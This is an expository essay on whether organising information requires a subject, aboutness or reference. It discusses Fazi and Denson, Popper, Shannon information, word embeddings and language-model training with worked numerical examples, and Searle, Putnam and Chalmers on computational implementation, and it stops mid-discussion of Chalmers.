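# Whether an AI system needs subjectivity, intentionality or reference to structure information

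## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Computers organise data by sorting records, grouping similar items, compressing files and building indexes. A large language model (a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before) also builds up a great deal of internal order from its training text. Philosophers disagree about whether this organising needs a subject who experiences anything, whether it needs a purpose or has to be about something, and whether its symbols need a link to things in the world. These are old questions in the philosophy of mind and in the theories of knowledge and information. Their present form comes from an exchange in 2024 and 2025 between M. Beatrice Fazi and Shane Denson, who both write on the philosophy of digital media.

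Structuring information here means putting data into stable relations (groups, orders, distances, rules) that they did not have in their original form. Three cases of sorting illustrate this. A river carries pebbles downstream and drops the heaviest where the current first slackens, so its bed grades from large stones to small. A librarian shelves books by subject. A program counts the words in each of ten thousand documents and groups documents with similar counts.

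The librarian seems to bring something extra. There is something it is like for her to see the books, and she wants readers to find things. She also knows that a book on whales is about whales, and that whales are sea animals, not words on a spine. The river has none of this. The program is the hard case because, like the river, it goes through physical steps that nobody attends to, yet the documents about whales end up together.

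### The claim that poses the question

*The Computational Search for Unity* (Fazi, 2024) uses "synthetic" in the sense in which to synthesise is to compose or put together, whereas in the phrase "synthetic media" the word usually suggests something fake. The announcement of a talk Fazi gave at Duke University (Duke FHI, *Synthesis in Generative AI*) applies the adjective to the processes by which an AI system produces its outputs, and expressly not to the outputs. Fazi takes the idea of organising or structuring information from Immanuel Kant, who held that a mind has to order and connect its representations, wherever they come from. In a human being this happens in thought, but saying the same of a language model would assume an answer to the question of whether it thinks.

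Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, therefore removes the reference to mind. He writes that what remains "would seem to require neither cognition nor representation" in any sense that we would have to understand as subjective, intentional or even referential.

Denson has a second reason for separating synthesis from representation. He reads Fazi as holding that synthesis is necessary but not sufficient for representation, and infers that one should be able to consider synthesis on its own terms. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a necessary condition may never occur without the thing that requires it. A polygon must have three sides to have three angles, but no polygon has one without the other. Denson sees the difficulty, noting that in Kant synthesis works on representations and also appears to produce them, so each may depend on the other.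 He allows that this may hold only for human minds, or only for a definition of information that already includes representation, and he calls his separation of the two provisional.

The claim concerns only the operation, so it is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. Denson thinks the output of language models is real language that refers, by and large, to the world people live in, whereas Fazi grants a model only "a world" of its own. He therefore disagrees with critics who compare machine text to lines of Wordsworth that a wave happens to leave on a beach. He also excludes only the kinds of representation that bring in a subject, aboutness or reference, which leaves room for thinner kinds.

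Fazi has a thinner one. She thinks that a model builds an internal "representational reality" out of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words as points in a space where distance reflects similarity of use. In her reply to Denson, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, she refuses to set representation aside even provisionally, because she holds that all computing, whether symbolic or neural, is representational. She also corrects his reading of her argument. He took her to base the reality of the outputs on a likeness between machine and human synthesis. She answers that she bases it on the claim that all production of language, by humans or anything else, synthesises representations into unified structures. Neither thinks that a model has to be conscious to structure text, but they disagree about what else comes with the structuring.

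### Subjectivity, intentionality, reference

Subjectivity means that the system itself has a point of view or experiences. The word also has a purely formal sense, which complicates this debate. Denson remarks that Fazi imputes no form of subjectivity to AI. Fazi replies that Kant's subject was a logical condition of knowledge, not a person or a stream of experience. She is willing to say that the activity of structuring acts as such a subject in a language model, without consciousness or intentionality. In this sense, the claim that structuring needs a subject is nearly true by definition, and it does not show whether the model experiences anything.

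Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) defines it as a power of *minds* to be about, represent or stand for things. The first, neutral wording is better here, because limiting intentionality to minds would settle by definition that machines either lack it or have minds. An intention is a purpose or plan to bring something about, and the encyclopedia warns against confusing it with intentionality. A fear of spiders, for example, is about spiders but is not a plan to do anything. Denson's article makes the two easy to confuse, since he writes at length about critics who demand a speaker's intention behind a text. In the sentence that poses the question, though, "intentional" stands next to "referential" and most naturally means aboutness.

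Reference is the relation between a symbol or an internal state and the particular thing or kind it stands for. It requires more than aboutness. A sailor looking for Atlantis has thoughts about Atlantis, but they refer to nothing because Atlantis doesn't exist. In Fazi's account, reference links a linguistic expression to what it represents in the world, and language models lack that link.

A representation, in the full sense, is an internal state that stands for something, is used as standing for it, and can be wrong. The last condition matters most. Coarse gravel in a river bed is a sign of fast water, as smoke is a sign of fire, and some philosophers hope to explain all aboutness through regularities of this kind. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, points out that they have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation. If a lorry tips coarse gravel into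 a slow stretch of river, a geologist who relies on it may be mistaken about the current, but the gravel is not. The librarian's belief that the atlas is on the third shelf, by contrast, can itself be wrong.

"Cognition" is the most loosely defined of these terms. It covers the processes by which a system acquires, keeps and uses knowledge, such as perceiving, remembering and inferring. Some people readily apply it to a chess program, while others reserve it for conscious creatures. Denson's qualifiers probably limit this word as well as "representation". If so, he doesn't rule out a minimal, mechanical kind of cognition.

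### Two things called information

"Organising information" is ambiguous too. Shannon information, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, is a measure, in bits, of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, whatever either of them means. The uncertainty of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of its values, and the information that Y carries about X is

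I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

the uncertainty about X less what remains once one knows Y.

Suppose half the pebbles in a river are large and half small, and half of them lie upstream and half downstream. Before anyone looks at a pebble's position, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its size. If the river has mixed the pebbles thoroughly, position carries 0 bits of information about size. If all the large ones lie upstream, it carries the full bit. If 90 per cent of the upstream pebbles are large and 90 per cent of the downstream ones are small, knowing a pebble's position leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its size, so position carries about 0.53 bits. The river's sorting produced this information, and no term in the calculation refers to a mind or a meaning.

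Semantic information is about something and can be assessed for truth or accuracy. In *How to Account for Information*, Floridi gives a stricter definition, under which data count as semantic information only if they are well-formed, meaningful and true. On his view, false information is not information, just as a false friend is not a friend. A catalogue entry that gives the right shelf for the atlas meets his definition, but the gradient of the pebbles does not, because it is not a statement of anything.

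Denson's claim of "neither" seems to hold if the information a system organises is Shannon information. If it is semantic information, then it is by definition about something, and the open question is whether the system uses that aboutness in organising it. For example, a program that groups documents may use only their word counts, even though the texts have meaning for their readers.

### Four readings of "requires"

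The verb in Denson's sentence hides a further ambiguity, which he does not take up. To claim that organising requires a subject (or aboutness, or reference) might be to claim any of these:

1. The organising would not happen without one.
2. Without one, it would not be the operation that it is.
3. A full description of it would have to mention one.
4. An explanation of why the order came out as it did would have to mention one.

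For the pebbles, the answer is no in each case. Gravity and moving water are enough to sort them. They are sorted by size if their size varies steadily with distance. A graph of diameter against distance describes this pattern, and although a geologist has to draw the graph, it shows only the pebbles' sizes and positions. The pattern occurs because slower water cannot carry heavier stones.

The library is different. A robot that reads barcodes could put every book where the librarian would have put it, and so could an earthquake, by an extremely unlikely chance, so the arrangement alone doesn't require anyone to experience anything. But the earthquake would not have shelved the books *by subject*. Shelving by subject is an operation whose order follows what the books are about, so on the second reading it requires aboutness, even if it doesn't require experience. Describing the arrangement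 is an intermediate case. A list of every book's position includes all the facts about positions but omits the fact that these forty volumes stand together because they all concern whales. Whether the list is complete depends on what one wants to know. Explaining the arrangement almost certainly involves a purpose, since the whale books stand together so that readers can find them. This is also true of the robot's shelving, where the purpose is that of whoever set up the scheme.

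Some cases are mixed. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, describes how a path forms in the jungle. An animal breaks through the undergrowth to get to water, others take the same track because it is easiest, and use widens it. No animal plans the path. It exists only because the animals wanted water, so an explanation of it should include their thirst, but a surveyor could map it without mentioning them. Popper thought that human language arose in a similar way, as a by-product of actions with other aims.

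The answer for the document program depends largely on how one describes what it does. The same run can be described as "grouping by word counts", which doesn't involve aboutness, or as "grouping by topic", which does. Someone who answers "no" with the first description in mind and someone who answers "yes" with the second may agree about everything that happens in the machine.

### Popper's tables of logarithms

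Popper gave a version of the "no" answer long before language models existed. He distinguished a first world of physical objects, a second of mental states, and a third of objective contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. He placed scientific knowledge in the third and called it "knowledge without a knower". According to the Society for the Philosophy of Information's *Classic Text in PI Epistemology without a Knowing Subject* (2013), the idea influenced information science and the philosophy of information.

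Popper argued against the feeling that a book without a reader is only paper with black spots on it. He answered that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left, and that a bird's nest is still a nest even if no bird ever lived in it. He then removed the author too, by imagining a computer that calculates and prints a series of books of logarithms to fifty decimal places. The books sit in libraries for years before anybody opens one, and no one ever sees many of the figures. Popper said each figure still contains objective knowledge, because it states a mathematical theorem.

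Popper's example supports a "no" about subjectivity only. The figures are about numbers, and a misprinted digit makes one of them false, so the example still involves aboutness and truth. Popper detaches content from any experiencing subject, but he does not show that one can do without content, which is closer to what Denson suggests about structuring. Popper is also discussing a product, the printed table, while Denson is discussing an operation. Popper deliberately separated questions about how an animal builds a structure from questions about the structure itself, which he argued presuppose only that some animal produced it.

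Popper concedes the objection that the marks count as a table of logarithms only for possible readers. To belong to the third world, a book must be decipherable by somebody, at least in principle, but he expressly requires no more than that. A book is a book because it has this disposition to be deciphered, even if nobody ever deciphers it, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. He imagines civilised successors of humanity, perhaps visitors from space, finding the unread tables and working them out.

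They would have a pattern to work from. In a table of logarithms to base ten, the entries for 2 and 3 are 0.30103 and 0.47712, which add up to 0.77815, the entry for 6. The same holds for every product in the table, apart from rounding. That pattern is in the marks whether or not anyone is looking, once the marks are taken as digits. The objection still has force because of that condition. In a later lecture, *Three Worlds*, Popper points out that editions of the Bible may differ vastly as physical objects and still be the same book, provided that they contain the same sequence of sentences. So the ink alone does not settle what the book is. Something has to fix which differences between marks matter, and Popper's only candidate is a possible reader. His tables can therefore exist without a reader, but they are tables only if a reader is possible.

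Popper's best-known thought experiment has the same limit. He imagines that all machines and all personal know-how vanish. Civilisation could recover after much suffering if the libraries survived, but it would take many millennia if they vanished too. That is good evidence that books can hold something nobody alive knows at the time. But in the scenario where the libraries survive, Popper also preserves the human capacity to learn from books, and without it the libraries would be no help.

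In *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, Krämer gives actual readers a larger role in the case of chatbots. She holds that these systems neither understand language nor have access to the world, and that people, by interpreting the flat text, restore the depth it lacks. Popper would presumably have replied that no actual reader is needed.

A different complaint concerns explanation. Popper held that we can learn a great deal about how scientists think by studying theories and arguments, but not the other way round. In *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, written in 1980, Haack (2019) objects that excluding the knowing subject damages the parts of his philosophy most worth keeping. He wants to say that scientists make mistakes and build on their predecessors' work, but he has to say it purely in terms of problems and theories, and she thinks this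 attempt fails. Her objection applies mainly to the fourth reading of "requires". A digit in the fiftieth decimal place can be wrong even if nobody ever notices, but if the next edition corrects it, the explanation will normally involve somebody who noticed the error or wrote a program to check for it.

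## How a machine organises data, step by step

A program that groups ten thousand documents by their word counts takes too many steps for anyone to follow. The same kind of method also works on just four words, with few enough steps for a reader to check each one by hand.

### Counting four words

Suppose a program reads a collection of sentences. Each time it finds *cat*, *dog*, *car* or *van*, it records whether *feed* or *drive* occurs nearby. These are the totals:

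| | feed | drive | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| dog | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| car | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| van | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| total | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The program matches strings of letters and adds one to a counter at each match. It has no entry for animals or vehicles.

Each word accounts for a quarter of the observations, so the entropy of the word is 2 bits by the formula used for the pebbles. The two contexts are equally common, so the entropy of the context is 1 bit. When the word is *cat*, the context is *feed* three times out of four, so the remaining uncertainty about the context is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits. The figure is the same for the other words. The mutual information between word and context is therefore 1 − 0.81, or about 0.19 bits.

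That number is an average over the whole table. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures a single pairing of a word w with a context c:

PMI(w,c) = log₂ [ P(w,c) / (P(w) P(c)) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the context occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if the word made no difference to the context. *Cat* and *feed* occur together in 6 observations, against an expected 4 (¼ × ½ × 32), so the PMI is log₂ 1.5 = 0.585. *Cat* and *drive* occur together in 2, against the same expected 4, which gives log₂ 0.5 = −1. Weighting each value by how often its pairing occurs gives back the mutual information, ¾ × 0.585 − ¼ × 1 ≈ 0.19 bits.

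Weaver points out in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can carry equal amounts of Shannon information. The table would still yield 0.19 bits if nonsense syllables replaced the four words.

### Turning the table into a space

Before the counting, the computer had no order among the words. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the one-hot vector, a simple way to feed words to a computer. Each word becomes a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Any two such lists are √2 apart, so *cat* is as far from *dog* as from *van*.

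In the PMI table, *cat* and *dog* share the row (0.585, −1), while *car* and *van* share the row (−1, 0.585). With the rows as coordinates, *cat* and *dog* fall on the same point and *car* lies 2.24 units away. This counts as structuring in the sense defined earlier, because the words did not have these distances when they entered the system.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then factors the table. It finds the single axis that reproduces the most of the table, then further axes at right angles to it. Here the main axis runs from *drive* to *feed*. *Cat* and *dog* sit at (0.585 + 1)/√2 = +1.12 on it, and *car* and *van* at −1.12. All four words sit at −0.29 on the remaining axis, so it doesn't distinguish them. A program can drop that axis and keep one number per word. Rebuilding the table from those numbers gives +0.79 and −0.79 where the original entries were 0.585 and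 −1, which loses some detail but keeps the grouping.

The program has only four numbers for the main axis, two positive and two negative, though a person looking at the axis will want to call it "animal or vehicle".

People usually expect such an axis to match something readers care about because of the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis, which people state in two directions. Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* gives it as the claim that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* has similar meanings resulting in similar distributions. Inferring meanings from counts requires Levy and Goldberg's version, which is riskier because *hot* and *cold* appear in much the same sentences. In both versions, the hypothesis is a claim about human languages, and the arithmetic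 doesn't rely on it. If it were false, the program would still find the same axis, but readers would have no use for it.

*Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) also defines data as structured "in respect to some feature" to the extent that we can use that feature to form an organised system of statements about the items and their interrelations. The four words are structured in respect to the neighbouring verb, because one statement covers them all: *cat* and *dog* go with *feed* three times in four, and *car* and *van* with *drive*. They have almost no structure in respect to their number of letters. The "we" in the definition has much the same role as Popper's possible reader.

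### A method that never builds the table

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that a program can arrive at the same order without writing the table down. They studied skip-gram with negative sampling, a training method used in word2vec, a popular program for making word embeddings. The program gives every word and every context a vector of adjustable numbers. It takes a pair that occurs in the text, such as *cat* and *feed*, and changes the two vectors to increase their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries). Then it pairs *cat* with k contexts drawn at random and changes the vectors to decrease these dot products.

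Levy and Goldberg collected all the terms of the training objective that involve one pair and asked where they balance. Write x for the dot product of the pair, #(w,c) for the number of times it occurs, |D| for the total number of observations, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of the objective is then

#(w,c) · σ(−x) − k · [#(w) · #(c) / |D|] · σ(x).

For the four words, with k = 1, every product starts at 0, where σ is ½. The slope for *cat* and *feed* is 6 × ½ − 4 × ½ = +1, so their product rises. For *cat* and *drive* it is 2 × ½ − 4 × ½ = −1, so their product falls. The product x stops changing at ln 1.5 = 0.405 for the frequent pairs and ln 0.5 = −0.693 for the rare ones. These are the PMI table's values of 0.585 and −1, converted to natural logarithms. In general, each product settles at PMI(w,c) − log k, so the vectors factor a PMI table shifted by a constant, although the program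 never stores that table.

The proof needs vectors long enough for every product to vary independently of the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) gives the requirement as at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts, and mentions later work that relaxes this assumption. Two dimensions are enough for the four-word table, but with real text the vectors are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, and their vectors had between 100 and 1,000 dimensions. With k = 1, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4 per cent at 100 dimensions and by 7.4 per cent at 1,000. When the vectors are too short, the method fits frequent pairs better than rare ones.

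A method that fits its objective well does not necessarily give people good results. On some language tasks, Levy and Goldberg found a large gap between how well a method optimised the objective and how well it did the task. They also knew of no formal proof that the training method gives similar vectors to words with similar contexts, although it seems obvious that it should.

### How a language model is trained

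A language model uses all the text before a word as context, not just two verbs as in the example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes large language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics, with a hierarchy whose bottom level consists of embeddings much like the older word vectors.

A tokenizer first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number. The model uses that number to look up a vector in a table of adjustable weights. These weights start out random, so the distances between the tokens' vectors are random too.

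The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by weight matrices to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. For each position, it scores that position and every earlier one by taking the dot product of the current position's query with each of their keys. It then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1 and adds the values together in those shares. For example, if the last position in "they feed the" gives *feed* a score of 2, *the* itself a score of 0, and *they* a score so low that its share is negligible, the shares for *feed* and *the* are about 0.88 and 0.12. The resulting vector at *the* therefore comes mostly from the value for *feed*. The layer then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure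 with its own weights.

The last layer leaves one vector Θ(X) for the context X. The model compares it with a vector E_v for every token v in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p̂(v|X) = exp(E_v · Θ(X)) / Σ exp(E_u · Θ(X)), summed over all tokens u.

The loss is −log p̂, where p̂ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. Backpropagation then calculates how much the loss would change, per unit of change, if each weight were changed slightly. These rates together form the gradient. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

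In a simplified example, the vocabulary is the four words, and the only contexts are *feed* and *drive*. An untrained model that gives each word a probability of ¼ has a loss of 2 bits. After *feed*, the true frequencies are ⅜ each for *cat* and *dog*, and ⅛ each for *car* and *van*. A model that outputs these frequencies as its probabilities, and swaps the animal and vehicle values after *drive*, has an average loss of 1.81 bits. No model can do better, because 1.81 bits is the uncertainty about the word that remains when the context is known. Training can therefore reduce the loss by at most 2 − 1.81 = 0.19 bits, which is the mutual information between context and word in the table.

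The updates also produce the grouping. While all four scores are still equal, training on *feed* raises the scores of *cat* and *dog* in proportion to ⅜ − ¼ = ⅛ and lowers those of *car* and *van* by the same amount. Training on *drive* does the reverse. *Cat* and *dog* get the same update in every context, so their vectors move together. One number per word is enough to reach the lowest loss. With *cat*, *dog* and *feed* at +0.74 and *car*, *van* and *drive* at −0.74, the formula above gives the correct probabilities of ⅜ and ⅛. The words have the same order as on the main axis of the PMI table.

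### Why better prediction brings order

A lookup table that listed every context with its frequencies would predict the four words just as well but would contain no distances. A model that predicts by comparing vectors is more constrained. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) gives the kind of proof that Levy and Goldberg lacked, for models that end in the formula above.

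In the proof, the loss above the unavoidable minimum splits exactly into two parts. One measures the model's error in the overall frequency of each token, and the other measures its error in the contexts in which each token occurs, averaged over tokens. Neither part can be negative, so if the total is small, both are small. A model that predicts words well from contexts must therefore also contain roughly the right distribution of contexts for every common word.

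Wang then compares words by the overlap of those distributions, using the Hellinger distance H, where H² = 1 − Σ √(p q) and p and q are the probabilities of each context for the two words. It is 0 for *cat* and *dog*. For *cat* and *car*, H² is 1 − 2√(3/16), about 0.13. If D is the squared distance between two words' embeddings, ε the prediction error and p_min the frequency of the rarer word, the theorem confines H to a band:

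√(1 − e^(−b²D/8)) − √(ε/p_min) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−B²D/8)) + √(ε/p_min).

The constants b and B depend on how widely the context vectors spread. With no prediction error, two words with the same distribution of contexts must have the same embedding, and words with different contexts must stay apart. This holds only if the context vectors vary in every direction in which word vectors could differ. Otherwise, *cat* and *dog* could be far apart in an unused direction without affecting the loss.

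The error term makes the theorem's guarantee weak for rare words. With a prediction error of 0.001, the margin is √0.01 = 0.1 for a word that makes up a tenth of the text. For a word that makes up one token in a thousand, the margin is 1, the whole range of H, so the theorem rules nothing out. Most words in a real vocabulary are rarer than that. Wang treats the result as an idealisation because it assumes the true probabilities of the language rather than those of a finite sample. In a small simulation, distances between the embeddings of 16 groups of tokens had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, although the model never received the groups.

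Prediction does not fix the coordinates either. In the four-word model, doubling every word's number and halving every context's number puts *cat* and *car* twice as far apart but leaves all the products, and hence the loss, unchanged. Wang states the general result that applying any invertible linear transformation to the context vectors, and a matching one to the word vectors, gives equally good predictions. The data therefore favour a relative order, and a particular distance means little by itself.

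### Shapes that follow from the counts

The grouping of the four words is a very simple shape. More elaborate shapes also follow from the statistics of text, and the clearest case is the months of the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on the time between them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is therefore the row above shifted by one place. The axes of such a table are always sine and cosine waves. If the strongest pair of waves completes one cycle a year, month number m gets the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), and the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order.

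Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings. They found the same circle inside large language models, where they have a close match but no proof. When they deleted every table entry that pairs one month with another, the circle survived in vectors of 1,000 dimensions. Words throughout the vocabulary, such as *ski* and *beach*, are also seasonal, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not enough. The theory doesn't cover how a language model uses context. For instance, "May" is also a verb, and if the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer.

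*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives another well-known regularity, that the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lands close to *queen*. The paper assumes that each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute multiplies the word's chance of occurring near other words by its own factor. PMI is a logarithm, and logarithms turn products into sums, so changing one attribute moves a word's vector by the same step wherever it starts. This result also holds when the pairs themselves, such as *king* and *queen*, are deleted. The attributes are an assumption about how text is produced, and the embedding method receives only the counts.

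Different results can depend on different features of the counts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Its vectors matched the factors of a table that records only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often. The main axis separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals. They showed that in a simplified version of training, stronger axes form earlier, so broad distinctions come before fine ones. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), an earlier related analysis, calculates the arrangement of the vectors from the data before any training. The four words would show no groups in a table of this kind, because each follows both verbs at least twice and their grouping depends entirely on how often.

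### From words to whole contexts

The vectors that a language model builds for whole contexts are also organised. To predict well, a model needs only the information from earlier tokens that helps predict later ones, so it can treat two openings alike if they lead to the same forecasts. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained networks on sequences from artificial sources with hidden states. For each sequence, the probability of each hidden state can be calculated from the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is called a "belief state", a technical term that doesn't imply that anything has beliefs. Shai and colleagues could recover these probabilities from the networks' internal vectors with a linear formula, a kind of probe, even where the theory predicted an intricate fractal pattern.

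*Transformers learn factored representations*, a follow-up by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), examines how a network represents several hidden processes at once. The researchers ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token, one of 432 possible numbers. Nothing in the data marked the five parts. Tracking all combinations of hidden states together takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the networks' internal vectors shrank to about 10 dimensions, even in larger networks with room for all 242. When the researchers linked the processes so that tracking them separately was somewhat less accurate, the networks still separated them at first and used more dimensions only later.

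*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) traces how a network organises data layer by layer. The training sequences record walks on a grid towards a target, and the best prediction of the next step depends only on the walker's position relative to the target and the time left. The first attention block extracts this information, and later layers turn it into probabilities for the next step.

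In all these cases the order helps prediction or at least fits it, but a low loss is not enough to preserve it, as Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *Structure Before Collapse*. Long passages of text hardly ever repeat, so most long contexts appear in the training text with only one next token. For such data, when every label is equally common, an established theory predicts that training to the end pushes contexts with different labels to equal distances from one another, whatever they have in common. They tested this prediction with toy languages. In one of them, an input such as "768 dark-red small-circle" always had the label "red circle", and "red square" counted as just as wrong as "blue star".

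Early in training, around the 30th pass through the 800 examples, the networks' vectors nevertheless grouped the inputs by shared colour and shape. By the 10,000th pass this order had weakened, most in the larger networks, and the vectors had moved towards being equally far apart. Some of the order could remain in earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues' results don't contradict Wang's theorem, which concerns the vectors of tokens and assumes the true probabilities of the language, under which similar contexts share possible continuations. A network that has memorised a finite list of examples no longer needs to share anything between them. Large language models normally see most of their training text only a few times, so the order may never fade much in practice. Still, the order inside a trained network depends on how training proceeds and when it stops, as well as on the data and the loss.

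### The terms used and the choices made

The description has used strings, counts, probabilities, logarithms, vectors, distances, weights and gradients. It has named *cat* and *feed*, but only as strings of letters. A few of its words suggest more than the process involves. "Prediction" stands for a list of probabilities, and the token the model predicts is already in the training file. "Loss" is a number that the training program calculates and reduces. People looking at the results supplied the phrase "animal or vehicle" and the names for the axes in the experiment with organisms.

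People made many choices in these procedures, and whether those choices give the operation a purpose is a separate question. Levy and Goldberg used Wikipedia as their corpus, counted two tokens on either side of each word, ignored words that occurred fewer than 100 times, and set k and the number of dimensions. The builders of a language model choose the training text, the vocabulary of tokens, the number of layers, the loss and when to stop training. In the small example, somebody chose the verbs, and the result depended on that choice. If the program had counted *wash* and *buy* instead, and found each of them four times with every word, every PMI value would be log₂ 1 = 0 and all four words would lie at the same point.

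## Whether computing needs an interpreter

According to a long-standing argument in the philosophy of mind, a machine does not compute by itself. It has voltages, but it counts, multiplies or predicts only if somebody reads those voltages as ones and zeros. If this is right, anyone who says a machine organises information by computing already assumes a mind, and Denson cannot do without a subject while still holding that the machine computes.

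### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) uses an example from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues, a gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The table shows the gate's behaviour in volts and then under two interpretations of the voltages.

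| Voltages | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V → 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V → 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V → 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V → 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the middle column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is logical AND. In the right-hand column, it is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. Engineers usually let the high voltage stand for 1, but the circuit doesn't require this. The same is true of a whole computer. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020) points out that inverting all its zeros and ones just gives a different physical representation.

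In a 1990 address, John Searle generalized from this sort of case, concluding that syntax is not intrinsic to physics and that an observer has to assign it. Programs work on syntax, meaning formal features such as being a 1 or being the same symbol as the one before. Physics describes properties such as mass, charge and voltage, and being a 1 is not one of them. Searle had already argued, in his better-known Chinese room argument, that syntax is not enough for meaning. In 1990 he went further and denied that a machine has even syntax by itself.

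Searle illustrated this with the wall behind him. So many molecules move in a wall, he said, that some pattern of their movements has the same formal structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. By the usual definition of running a program, the wall was therefore running WordStar. Searle thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he didn't think this would help, because someone would still have to assign ones and zeros to the machines that met it. So his argument can hold without its most famous example, as the gate shows.

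### How a rock implements any automaton

Hilary Putnam had already given a proof of much the same idea in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). The proof relies on a simple definition of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. As *Physical Computing* (2022) states it, the definition requires a mapping between the computation's states and physical states, and requires the physical states and transitions to mirror the computational ones.

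Putnam's computations are finite automata, abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule for passing from one to the next. For example, one automaton alternates between two states, A and B, so its first four steps are A, B, A, B. Putnam's method is a way to match these steps to the physical states of a rock.

1. Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:04. Light, heat and gravity reach it from outside, and Putnam argued that a system open to such influences never returns to exactly the same total physical state.
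2. Divide the time into four minutes. Let s1 be the set of all the physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second, and so on. No state belongs to two of these sets.
3. Define "A" as "s1 or s3", and "B" as "s2 or s4".
4. The rock is now in A for the first minute, in B for the second, in A for the third and in B for the fourth. The laws of physics, together with the rock's surroundings, bring about each change, so the transitions are causal ones.

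The same method works for any rock and any automaton. If the automaton runs through the states A, A, B, C, we count the rock's states s1 and s2 as A, s3 as B and s4 as C. Any ordinary open system therefore implements any finite automaton, for as many steps as we like.

The construction covers only automata without inputs and outputs. The rock no longer qualifies as an implementation once certain physical events, such as typing, have to count as inputs and others, such as printing, as outputs. Putnam still showed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that outward behaviour. He had pioneered functionalism, which identifies mental states with states of functional organisation, and he now remarked, in a passage that Bishop and Nasuto quote, that functionalism "would imply behaviourism".

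In step 3, somebody who has already run the automaton, on paper or in their head, defines A and B to fit the answer. The rock supplies only four distinguishable minutes, as would a candle or a glass of water.

### What the rock would have done

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an automaton's rule covers more than one run. It specifies what follows from every state, including states the machine never visits, and a physical system that implements the automaton would have to follow the rule from those states too. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:01, it would have entered a physical state outside the four sets, and Putnam's definitions don't settle whether that state is A or B, or what should follow it. By contrast, an electronic switch that alternates between two positions keeps alternating when the room gets warmer. Ma and Kanai (2026) argue similarly in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*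 that a single trajectory can fit many computations, but a real mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories.

Chalmers found that this demand is still too weak. A system can meet it with only two parts, a clock that passes through its states in order whatever else happens and a dial that stays where it is. Steady radioactive decay in a rock might serve as the clock, and a permanent scratch on its surface as the dial. When the dial is in its first position, we label the successive clock states A, B, A, B. When it is in its second, we label them B, A, B, A. Every combination of clock and dial then has a successor that obeys the rule, wherever the system starts, so the conditionals are true even though the implementation is as empty as before.

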